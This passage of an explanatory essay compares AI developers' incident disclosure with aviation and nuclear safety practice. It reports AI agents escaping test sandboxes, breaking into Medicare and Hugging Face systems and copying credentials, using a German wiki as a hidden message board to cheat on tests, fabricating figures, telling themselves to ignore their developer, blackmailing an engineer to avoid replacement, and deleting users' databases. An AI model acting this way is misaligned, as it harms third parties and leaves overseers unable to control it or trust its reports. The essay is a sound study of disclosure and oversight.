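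- On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that the company's response "was not good enough".

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). Anews dates OpenAI's discovery to mid-August, so OpenAI knew for almost four weeks before it told the agency. Better monitoring is the remedy for the first eight weeks, when OpenAI did not know about the breach, but OpenAI chose not to tell the agency during the next four.

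Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to anyone, and because its staff had seen the breach as a matter for technical contacts. Both explanations are believable, and neither suggests that OpenAI meant to hide the breach. But the model had copied credentials, and the agency needed to know at once so that it could replace them, even if OpenAI could not yet explain how the model had got in.

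The delay mattered more because the agency had no other source. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed Services Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not emailed. OpenAI also deserves some credit for reporting something it could probably have kept quiet. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used emails and text messages to show that there were delays and worries in Canberra too.

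Kwon said OpenAI would now notify those affected immediately, even with partial information. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and an alarm goes off if a model uses the internet in a way it should not. In the week before the hearing, this monitoring let the company tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours.

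Finding the older cases is much harder. OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, searching about 50 petabytes of data with around 7,000 processors at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. It has told over 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. That figure shows how much OpenAI's staff had missed at the time, though not how serious the incidents were.

### Who found the other incidents

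The July incident that prompted this review involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. During a test, OpenAI's agents got out of the closed environment they were meant to work in and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out that its own agents had probably carried it out until four days later, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

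Outsiders also revealed that, in the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents had taken over a little-used German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They reconstructed the deleted pages from the site's edit history and published their findings on 4 September. The agents had used the wiki as a message board and, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, to help them cheat in tests.

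OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks. According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, OpenAI said it had not disclosed the episode because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported. OpenAI called it misalignment, meaning behaviour that does not fit a model's intended goals, instructions or limits. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* adds that the company had handled the Hugging Face breach under an ordinary security procedure but had no such procedure for misalignment.

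| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | When others learned, and from whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model put a file on the internet so that it could cite it | October 2025 | 25 May 2026 | 16 September 2026, from OpenAI |
| Agents took over a German wiki | Spring 2026 | Some weeks before September | 4 September, from outside researchers and Reuters |
| A model entered the Medicare service | 18 June 2026 | Mid-August | 10 September (the agency), from OpenAI; 24 September (the public), from the prime minister |
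| Agents broke into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July 2026 | 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face; later in July OpenAI said its agents were responsible |

The wiki case comes closest to concealment, because officials knew about it and decided not to publish. They may have thought it minor. But OpenAI was already in considerable trouble over Hugging Face, and another story about agents using somebody else's website would have made that worse. The evidence does not show which reason mattered more. NDTV notes that OpenAI also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a store of software packages, only after others had reported it.

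Like OpenAI, other developers were slow to report incidents. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to an Anadolu Agency report. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* says that Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also reported such incidents months late. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breach of Australian government sites. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this, but reporting the search is still more useful than saying nothing.

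### OpenAI's reporting process

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with reports on six incidents. In one, a model used an access key that somebody had exposed by mistake, failed to find the earnings figures it wanted and made them up. In another, an unreleased model wrote notes to itself that included directions to ignore its developer's messages, and OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe how the new process works:

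1. Any employee can flag a possible incident.
2. Safety and alignment staff decide whether OpenAI should disclose it. An employee who disagrees can appeal to senior leaders.
3. If a case is ready, OpenAI aims to publish within six business days. If it needs a little more investigation, the target is 12.
4. Complex cases, generally those that involve third parties, take longer. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* notes that they have no fixed timetable.

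The deadlines are therefore firmest when nobody outside OpenAI is affected. The company said that the Hugging Face incident would have gone on the slow track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), and the Medicare breach presumably would have too. The slower track is reasonable in that the victim may need time to repair its systems before the flaw becomes public, and OpenAI says it may publish an early notice in such cases. But a short deadline would do the most good for the private warning to the victim, which is separate from the public report.

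The process should still speed up disclosure. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI admitting that its earlier disclosures were "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", partly because it had saved findings for the launch of a new model. By the dates in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI discovered the October 2025 file upload on 25 May 2026 and disclosed it 114 days later. A publication deadline would not shorten the time OpenAI took to find the incident, which was about seven months.

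OpenAI says the six reports are a first set and do not reflect the full range or severity of its incidents. Its staff also choose which cases to publish. Outsiders can learn from each report but cannot use the reports to judge how often OpenAI's models misbehave.

### What system cards contain

The main document a developer publishes about a model is its system card, which usually appears with the model and can run to over a hundred pages. It typically covers the safeguards the developer added, attempts to make the model break its rules, and tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon or break into a computer.

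Developers can be frank in system cards. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) reported that, in an invented scenario, the model often tried to blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it. But for years, publishing these cards was voluntary. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card and told TechCrunch that the model was not at the frontier and did not need one.

A system card is also a poor operating manual. It describes how a model behaved in the developer's own tests before release, while a deployer wants to know how the model will behave in a particular product and what has changed since last month. It may also include material the deployer has little use for, such as a chapter on biological weapons when the deployer is a bank.

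Even a relevant warning may not be enough. In July 2026 several developers reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and databases without permission, although OpenAI had warned of such risks. This account comes from OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage, so the details may be unreliable. Tesla's instructions to Autopilot drivers were not enough either. Requiring confirmation before the system deletes a database would protect people who had never read the warning.

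Deployers can also get warnings while a model is running. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for programmers, describes alerts that OpenAI can send when a model may be misbehaving in a deployer's product. An alert may give a category of concern, but not a transcript or a full investigation, and sometimes it gives no reason. An alert can also indicate that OpenAI has paused a request. According to the guide, this means OpenAI registered a block, but it "does not confirm that execution stopped".

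The relief-valve light at Three Mile Island likewise showed only the command sent to the valve, not the valve's position. OpenAI at least explains the limitation in its instructions and tells deployers to check their own records, but the person on duty may not remember this.

### The transparency index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, December 2025) measured disclosure more broadly. It scored 13 developers from 0 to 100 on how much they disclosed about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score was 40, down from 58 the year before.

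IBM scored highest, at 95. Anthropic scored 46, OpenAI 35, and xAI and the image company Midjourney 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used and the effects of their models after release.

Part of the drop from 58 to 40 came from changes to the index. The researchers had added harder questions and some secretive companies, including xAI and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek, so the drop exaggerates how much any one company changed. The index also counts what a company discloses, not whether it is true or useful to a deployer. For example, a developer could score well on training data without disclosing that its agent deletes files.

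The scores are better evidence about incentives. The biggest American developers scored in the middle, and the researchers suggested that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but gain little from a very high one. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may care more about documentation than ordinary ChatGPT users do. But IBM is only one company, and other explanations are possible.

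### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act does the most for deployers. Since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build products on those models. The documentation has to explain the model's capabilities and limitations well enough for those companies to meet their own legal duties, and developers have to keep it up to date. The EU can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

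The Act also covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Their suppliers will have to provide instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and how people should supervise it. These instructions are the closest thing in AI law to the aircraft manuals that now have to describe MCAS. But in July 2026 the EU postponed most of the high-risk rules until December 2027 or August 2028.

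American states have focused on requiring developers to inform the government. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a report, which can be a system card, when they release a new or substantially changed frontier model. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, the same as in the 2020 aircraft Act.

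California defines these incidents narrowly, as mostly those involving death, injury or a catastrophic risk, and some in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The Medicare breach probably does not qualify, because nobody was hurt and the files held no personal records. If it does, OpenAI missed the 15-day deadline by more than a week.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois has turned to audits, which could reveal problems a developer has missed or chosen not to report. Neither a report to a state office nor an audit necessarily reaches the deployer whose product depends on the model.

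There is no comparable federal law. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for safety. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. The Associated Press reported that the companies would in effect supervise themselves (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026).

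### Reasons to keep quiet and reasons to speak

A developer that publishes a lot about its failures can look worse than a rival that publishes nothing, just as a carmaker that collects better crash data reports more crashes. Details about training can also help competitors copy a model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has acknowledged the competitive pressure and wrote in September that competition should never justify recklessness, according to Mediafax's *Sam Altman se alătură șefului Anthropic și cere un ritm mai lent*.

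Legal risk also encourages silence. The Australian government was considering whether the Medicare breach had broken the law. Any company in OpenAI's position would know that its notice could become evidence against it, and lawyers often advise clients to establish the facts before admitting anything. OpenAI's explanation for its delay is consistent with that advice, but also with ordinary caution.

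Developers' best argument for secrecy is that some information helps attackers. A detailed account of how an agent got into a website shows attackers how to do it again. They could also use a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, or a test result that shows which steps in making a weapon the model explains well. Security researchers have long accepted a delay in publishing such details for this reason. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which covers flaws it finds in other companies' software, limits who inside OpenAI can see the reports.

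This argument justifies withholding the method, at least until someone has fixed the weakness, but it does not justify failing to tell the victim. OpenAI could have told Services Australia in August without publishing anything, and the same policy on software flaws assumes that OpenAI will talk to the company affected. The argument also does not fit the German wiki very well, since the agents there were posting on a website that anyone could read.

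But developers also have reasons to be open. Openness can limit the damage when a story is going to come out anyway. After OpenAI apologised, Albanese called the company "very constructive and open", according to Mediafax's *Compania OpenAI și-a cerut scuze public*. Deployers want to avoid unpleasant surprises in their own products and can take their business elsewhere. A developer that expects regulation may also prefer to help write it. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support compulsory incident reporting because it would set "clear expectations".

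A company gains these benefits mostly when it discloses things that others might discover. The benefits are weakest for incidents that only the developer can see, where the public depends most on the developer.

### The call for aviation-style reporting

On 15 September, the day before OpenAI published its framework, Altman spoke at Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's conference in San Francisco. He said that "some degree of accidents are unavoidable with new technology" and pointed to the FAA and the NTSB as models, according to The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026). He wanted the industry to report its accidents openly and learn from each one quickly. Financial Express' *‘Trust us’* quotes his later clarification that he was not comparing Hugging Face to a plane crash, which he called "a much worse thing". He meant that learning from small accidents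 might prevent large ones.

Aviation history gives him some support. Airbus crews had tried to override their autopilots by hand in at least three incidents before the Nagoya crash, and a faster response to those incidents might have saved the 264 people who died there. AI developers now have a long list of minor incidents that could help them prevent serious ones.

The NTSB investigates crashes independently of airlines and manufacturers, and the FAA can ground an aircraft. Under OpenAI's process, its own staff report to the company, which then decides what to tell the public. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August, but it relies on the company's goodwill to get records because it lacks the NTSB's legal power to obtain them. Altman has also supported independent auditors and federal safety requirements, so he is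 not asking the public to rely on the companies alone.

Critics have attacked the industry's approach. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* said of the reporting standard that "we should expect more meltdowns". Fried and Sabin report that, according to many security experts, basic security controls could have prevented many of these incidents. If they are right, the industry has less to learn from its accidents than Altman implied, and more to gain from precautions that other companies already take. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, partly agreed, saying that models had improved faster than expected but that the company also had things to fix internally.

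In Australia, critics called for compulsory notification and heavier fines, and the government was considering a reporting requirement for security incidents involving AI. Such a rule would have covered the Medicare breach, but perhaps not the German wiki case, which OpenAI did not count as a security incident. The reporting deadline would also need to run from when a company first suspects a breach. Otherwise, OpenAI's four weeks of fact-finding could have been legal.

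Aviation's other useful practice is sharing information about incidents across companies, which nuclear utilities also do through INPO. AI developers could similarly share the details of an agent's break-in privately with each other, which would address much of the security objection to publishing them. Developers have less reason to cooperate than the utilities do, because they compete for the same customers. But like the utilities, they could be hurt by each other's incidents, since the public may not distinguish one company's rogue agent from another's.

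## What the cases share and where they differ

| Case | What operators did not know | Who knew | What silence or delay saved | First blamed | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | The water gauge could rise while the reactor lost water | Engineers at B&W and staff at the NRC | B&W did not have to tell customers that their crews had learned a wrong rule | The operators | Simulators that match each plant; INPO |
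| Therac-25, 1985–87 | The machine could overdose patients and had already done so | AECL knew of earlier injuries, but apparently not of the software faults | AECL's sales, and perhaps its position in a lawsuit | Nobody, then the software | Hardware protection |
| Air Inter 148, 1992 | They had probably set a descent rate instead of an angle | Nobody at the time, though both modes were well known | Nothing | Unclear | Clearer figures on the control panel |
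| Nagoya, 1994 | How to leave go-around mode, and how far the stabilizer had moved | Airbus, and China Airlines in part | Airbus did not have to call the aircraft unsafe | Unclear | An autopilot that usually disconnects when a pilot opposes it |
| San Francisco, 2013 | The autothrottle would not maintain the speed | Boeing and some regulators | Possibly the cost of a redesign | The crew | Requests for better manuals, training and alerts |
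| 737 MAX, 2018–19 | MCAS existed | Boeing and some FAA staff | Simulator training | Disputed | A weaker MCAS, simulator training and a disclosure law |
| Tesla Autopilot | Autosteer had switched off, in some crashes | Tesla had data on some crashes | Perhaps some sales | The drivers | A software recall |
| Cruise, 2023 | The car had dragged a pedestrian (unknown to regulators) | Some Cruise staff | Three more weeks with a driverless permit | The robotaxi | A suspended permit and fines |
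| OpenAI's agent in the Medicare system, 2026 | The agent had broken in | Nobody for two months, then OpenAI | Four weeks without bad publicity | OpenAI | Live monitoring and publication targets |

In most of these cases, someone at the manufacturer had at least part of the missing information before the accident or soon after. But only the 737 MAX involved a large, identifiable saving. Most of the other companies avoided something smaller, such as an awkward letter to customers, and several may never have decided to keep quiet. A heavy fine might deter a company from hiding a fact to save money, but it would do little about a customer department that neglects to answer an engineer's memo.

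All these cases were also serious enough for somebody to investigate. Makers must sometimes have left out a fact without anyone getting hurt, or prevented an accident by sending a warning in time. The table includes no such cases, so it cannot show how often omissions lead to harm.

### When silence counts as bad news

Economists have a reason to expect makers to disclose bad news even when no law requires it. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) recounts how Grossman and Milgrom showed in 1981 that a seller who can prove any true claim will reveal all its information, a result economists call unravelling.

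Suppose five makers sell similar aircraft that require 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 days of simulator training for pilots, respectively. Each maker can prove its own figure, and airlines prefer less training.

1. An airline that knows nothing expects the average, 2 days, from each maker.
2. The makers that need 0 and 1 days can beat that, so they publish their figures.
3. The silent makers now average 3 days, so the 2-day maker publishes too.
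4. The last two average 3.5 days, so the 3-day maker publishes.
5. Only the 4-day maker is still silent, and the airline can work out why.

Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, note that economists have used this argument to conclude that many financial disclosures do not need regulation. But the argument fails if buyers do not know there is anything to disclose. For example, diners who have never heard of hygiene grades learn nothing when a restaurant does not post one.

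Airlines were in this position with MCAS. They knew to ask how much training the MAX needed, and Boeing was eager to tell them it needed little, but they did not know to ask about a function that might have changed the answer.

Li and Schipper (2025), in *Disclosure under Unawareness*, tested a similar situation in an experiment. Some buyers knew that a product had two qualities they could not see, while others knew about only one. As the theory predicts, the sellers' information came out in the first group but not in the second. However, they found that the difference arose because buyers became confused when sellers naively mentioned the second quality. The experiment therefore supports the theory's prediction better than the reasoning behind it.

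A seller with a fairly good product can also lose by disclosing. In Halpern and Piermont's example, a meal is worth 1, 2 or 3 to a diner, depending on the restaurant. A diner who has not heard of grades thinks half the restaurants are worth 1 and a quarter each are worth 2 and 3, so a meal seems worth 1.75 on average. If the middle restaurant posts its grade:

- A diner who understands the grade will pay 2.
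- A diner who thinks the same grade covers the worst restaurants too will pay only 1.33.

If the restaurant must set one price and has no costs, it should post the grade only if it is more than 87.5 percent sure that diners will understand it, because 2 × 0.875 = 1.75. A maker with a modest problem may similarly keep quiet because it expects customers to overreact. This may be part of the reason Boeing's employees did not want to present MCAS as new in 2013, although the concerns they wrote down were about cost and certification. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) also gives an example in which an informed party earns more by keeping the other side unaware of a possibility.

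Even buyers who know what to ask may not learn much when a maker stays silent, because the maker may not know the answer. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* credits Dye with studying this problem in 1985. Suppose there are now ten aircraft makers, two for each number of training days from 0 to 4, and one of each pair has not worked out its figure. Those five have nothing to publish, so the informed makers whose aircraft require 3 and 4 days can also stay silent without being identified. The aircraft from the seven silent makers require 17 days in total, so an airline expects about 2.4 days for each. That is less than the two informed makers' true figures, so they gain by staying silent.

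Unravelling is also weaker in practice than in theory. *Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) summarises earlier experiments in which sellers often withheld bad news about a single quality and buyers remained too optimistic about it.

This is a good argument for a disclosure law with specific questions. If every maker has to describe any system that moves the controls without a command, a regulator can notice a missing answer without having heard of MCAS.

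### What a maker saves and what it risks

Suppose a maker expects to sell 2,000 aircraft and can save $500,000 on each by leaving a system out of the training, or $1 billion in total. An accident caused by the omission would cost it $20 billion in compensation, lost orders and grounded aircraft. These numbers are invented, but they show what the decision depends on:

- If the chance of such an accident is 1 percent, its expected cost is $200 million, and the maker gains $800 million by leaving the system out.
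- If the chance is 10 percent, the expected cost is $2 billion, and the maker loses $1 billion.
- The maker breaks even at 5 percent, because $1 billion is 5 percent of $20 billion.

A fine of $1 million, the maximum for one violation under the 2020 aircraft law, would remove only 0.1 percent of the saving.

The biggest problem with this calculation is the probability, because the maker's estimate of it depends on the same assumptions that made the omission look harmless. If Boeing's staff believed that pilots would correct MCAS within four seconds, they would have put the risk close to zero, and almost any saving would have seemed worthwhile.

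The calculation also leaves out costs that the maker does not pay. If passengers, airlines and others bear another $20 billion, the omission costs more than it saves overall at any probability above 2.5 percent, but it remains profitable for the maker up to 5 percent. The maker's share of the total cost can be much smaller than half. Three Mile Island cost $1 billion to $2 billion directly, and B&W's settlement with the plant's owner was worth at most $37 million, less than 4 percent of the direct cost.

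Timing also matters, because the maker saves money with each sale, while the accident may happen years later, when the managers who made the decision have moved on. The calculation depends on somebody comparing the savings with the cost of an accident, and there is little sign that anyone at B&W or AECL did. Even Boeing seems to have drifted into its decision as MCAS became more powerful.

### The nearest person takes the blame

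How much the maker loses also depends on whom people blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people often blame an operator who had little control over what the system did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Three Mile Island is one of Elish's main examples. Two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline. An Associated Press story about the NRC's report began with the operators' mistakes and mentioned the poor control room design only at the end.

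Her other main example is Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked its airspeed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight computers stopped protecting the aircraft from a stall. One pilot pulled the nose up while the other pushed it down, and neither could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The nose rose so far that the computer rejected the angle-of-attack reading as invalid and turned off the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the reading became valid again and the warning resumed.

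Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced them on this aircraft. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Elish thinks the certification rules encourage this focus, because under them an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, even if the pilot then fails to cope.

The idea fits Tesla's response to Autopilot crashes fairly well, because the company stressed the driver's responsibility even in its recall report. Elish also discusses an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Two months later, the NTSB reported that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that Uber's system had switched off the car's own automatic braking.

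The Therac-25 case fits less well. Elish acknowledges that the press blamed a computer for the overdoses, not the technicians. She suggests that this was partly because the facts did not emerge until nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already blamed the maker. But the news story she cites is from 1986, at most 18 months after that overdose. Her better explanation is that the technicians had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned unless patients reported pain.

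Neither the Cruise car nor OpenAI's agent had an outside operator to blame. After the MAX crashes, Boeing received much of the blame, but prosecutors tried its chief technical pilot rather than the managers who approved the MCAS redesign. Although the jury acquitted him, the prosecution suggests that a fairly junior employee of the manufacturer can also be blamed.

Some operators made serious mistakes. The San Francisco crew could see their speed, and a rule required them to abandon the landing. The Tesla driver in Florida knew he was looking for his phone. The crew and the driver deserve more blame than the Three Mile Island operators, whose instruments and training both misled them. When assigning blame, it helps to ask whether the operator had the relevant information, could understand it, and had time to act on it.

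Elish's idea does not clearly separate operators who lacked information from operators who had it. She accepts that the Air France pilots had enough information to recover, but argues that the design and their training made it hard for them to use. If the idea covers both groups, it can excuse almost anyone. Her evidence is a few famous accidents and their press coverage, so it does not show how often operators are unfairly blamed. Ethiopia's report on flight 302 made the opposite mistake and largely left out the crew.

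The idea still helps explain incentives. In the invented calculation above, suppose that blaming the crew halves what an accident costs the maker. The break-even probability then rises from 5 to 10 percent, so the maker can profitably take twice the risk.

### Disclosure duties and simulators

Disclosure duties have a mixed record. Regulators learned too little under the rules in force before Three Mile Island and the Therac-25 accidents, partly because a company had to recognise that it had something to report. The Standing General Order improves on this by requiring reports of car crashes, which companies usually know about, but Cruise still filed a false report under it. The 2020 aircraft law requires disclosure about possible failures before they happen, which should be better still once the FAA fully implements it.

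The Ethiopian crash suggests that operators also need practice. In the 737-300 experiment, experience helped pilots with some tasks but not much with the aborted takeoff, which they rarely perform. Simulators should therefore help most with rare events.

A simulator can only reproduce what its builders know and choose to include. The simulators that the Three Mile Island operators and the Nagoya captain used left out the behaviour that later misled them. Practice on a simulator like that may make operators more confident in a wrong mental model.

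### Confidential reporting

Operators are often the first to notice odd behaviour, but reporting it may mean admitting a mistake. The United States addresses this problem in aviation with the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for the FAA. According to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from AOPA, an American pilots' association, the FAA set up the system after an investigation into a 1974 airline crash found that different parts of the aviation system were not sharing information.

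The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) invites pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics or anyone else to report actual or potential safety problems. The reports go to NASA rather than the FAA because the FAA can punish the people who file them. NASA employs active and retired pilots, retired controllers and retired mechanics to work on the reports.

Reporting also gives people some protection from punishment. If the FAA later finds that a pilot broke a rule, it can waive the penalty under these conditions:

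- The pilot did not break the rule deliberately.
- The event did not involve a crime or an accident, or raise doubts about the pilot's competence or qualifications.
- The FAA has not found the pilot guilty of another violation in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent the report within 10 days of the event, or of the date when they knew or should have known about the violation.

The law firm Shackelford's *FAA Updates Aviation Safety Reporting Program* explains that the FAA waives only the penalty and can still record the violation. The protection is therefore narrower than its common name, immunity, suggests. If somebody reports an event that the programme excludes, such as a crime, NASA passes on the report with the person's identity.

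The system is well suited to collecting reports of automation surprises. A pilot who misses an altitude because of a mode mistake has usually broken a rule by accident, and has a good reason to report it within 10 days. Trippe and Mauro found their 234 surprises in reports of this kind. But reporting is voluntary, so the number of reports does not show how common a problem is. It is also hard to tell how many accidents the system has prevented.

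NASA's reporting system would have helped less in some of these cases. The Lion Air aircraft crashed the morning after its difficult flight from Denpasar, so only a proper entry in the maintenance log could have warned the next crew in time. The system's waiver protects people from FAA penalties, such as losing a pilot's licence, but not from their employers. It would not have protected a Boeing engineer who annoyed the company by writing to NASA about MCAS. The waiver also gives companies no reason to report their own faults.

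### Independent investigation

An independent investigation can reveal what no party knew or wanted to say. Without the inquiry into Air Inter 148, nobody would have worked out which mode the autopilot was in. The Therac-25 accidents had no official inquiry, and the causes of three of the overdoses are still uncertain.

International rules already require states to investigate airline accidents. IFALPA's *Publication of Final Reports* (2025) explains that the investigating state must send a preliminary report within 30 days, or sooner if it finds an urgent safety problem. The final report should follow within a year if possible.

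States publish many final accident reports very late or never. According to The Straits Times' *Publication of air crash probes falls short, safety advocates say*, Mark Searle, safety director of the airline association IATA, said on 12 November 2026 that states publish final reports for only about half of the accidents they investigate, adding, "I don't think 50% is acceptable."

The exact share depends on who is counting:

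- IATA (2024) put it at under 49 percent for accidents from 2018 to 2023.
- A submission in 2025 counted 140 completed investigations out of 268 over the same years, or 52 percent, according to AVweb's *Half of International Air Accident Probes Lack Final Reports*.
- IATA's safety report of March 2026 gave 63 percent for 2019 to 2023.
- The Flight Safety Foundation found 58 percent for 2020 to 2024, but only 41 percent for fatal accidents.

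IATA's latest figure is therefore rather better than the "half" in its complaint. Some states may have finished their reports late, which would improve the figures for the same accidents over time. But the 41 percent is worrying, because reports matter most for fatal accidents. The missing reports include those on the Air India crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people, and the China Eastern crash of 2022.

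Hassan Shahidi, who runs the Flight Safety Foundation, said states usually blame a shortage of expert staff. Some cases are also politically sensitive, because investigators suspect that somebody crashed the aircraft deliberately. IATA suggests that safer flying has also contributed, because many states have had less practice at investigating accidents. There was one accident for every 268,703 flights in 2005 and one for every 760,000 in 2025. IATA (2025) has asked for help for states that cannot afford an independent investigation authority.

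Airlines have an interest in who gets blamed, but groups representing manufacturers, airports, pilots and controllers joined IATA in making this complaint in the position paper that IFALPA published. These groups would disagree about many individual accidents, so their agreement here makes it unlikely that the complaint is just an attempt to shift blame.

### Liability

Lawsuits can make it more expensive for companies to withhold information, and they can reveal company records that would otherwise stay private. Much of what is known about the Therac-25 comes from records disclosed this way. The $243 million verdict against Tesla is also a stronger deterrent than most of the fines in these cases, although Tesla has appealed.

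But victims may not know which records to ask for, as in the Tesla case, and companies can settle first, as B&W did. Companies can also delay a warning because they fear a lawsuit. A law could reduce that delay by preventing victims from using a prompt safety notice as proof of fault, while still letting them sue over the harm.

The evidence for all five remedies comes mostly from before-and-after comparisons in which several things changed at once. The strongest comparison in any of the cases concerns a design change. The Therac-25's software error was also present in the Therac-20, where protective circuits made it harmless. Designing a system to stay safe when operators don't understand it is often a better remedy than informing them better.

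### Too much information

A common objection to disclosure is that operators already have too much to read. Boeing made a version of this argument when it defended the MAX manual. The objection is partly right. The flood of alarms at Three Mile Island made the important facts harder to find. The Air France crew received several warnings at once, and one discouraged the right response. The buyers' confusion in Li and Schipper's work suggests that merely mentioning an unfamiliar problem can make decisions worse.

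The objection is strongest for material that operators have to read during an emergency. It is much weaker for training, and weaker still for regulators, who have time to read and can ask questions. Even regulators can miss something among many documents, as the FAA did with MCAS. The remedy there was a single complete description, which would have given FAA staff less to read.

A reasonable test of whether operators need to know a fact is whether it would change what they do. The fact that MCAS works only with the flaps up passes, because a pilot could respond by leaving the flaps down. So does the fact that the 777's autothrottle stops controlling the speed in HOLD. The code that calculates the stabilizer's movement fails the test. The maker should not apply the test alone, since it may save money by deciding that a fact is unimportant.

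### Systems their makers do not fully understand

Another objection is that aviation's remedies depend on the maker understanding what it has built. AI developers only partly understand their systems, so they cannot write a complete manual or design a simulator exercise for every failure. Certification is difficult for the same reason. Engineers can estimate how often two sensors will fail together, but they have no comparable way to calculate how often an agent will try to break into a website.

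This is a good reason to doubt that a manual or a one-time approval would work as well for AI as for aircraft. But the difference is smaller than it looks, because AECL did not know about its software faults and Boeing did not know how airline pilots would respond to MCAS. Aviation developed incident reporting and independent investigation largely because makers could not predict everything, so those remedies should transfer to AI better than remedies that depend on a complete description of the system.

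AI has an advantage in record-keeping. OpenAI had kept enough records to search for its agents' break-ins months later, while the recorders on Air Inter 148 did not store the mode that investigators most wanted to know. Such records could be very useful to an independent investigator, who would need a legal right to see them.

Developers' ignorance also makes some rules more important. As Dye's problem shows, outsiders cannot learn much from a company's silence, because the company may not have looked for faults. A duty to disclose known faults would therefore leave a large gap unless developers also had to run certain tests and report the results, good or bad. Developers also need no special understanding of AI to tell a victim promptly about a break-in, which OpenAI failed to do in the Medicare case.

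However, copying aviation's rules would not guarantee aviation's results. For decades, states have had a treaty duty to investigate airline accidents, yet many final reports are still missing. AI investigators would probably face the same shortage of experts, and many of the people who understand the systems work for the companies that would be under investigation.
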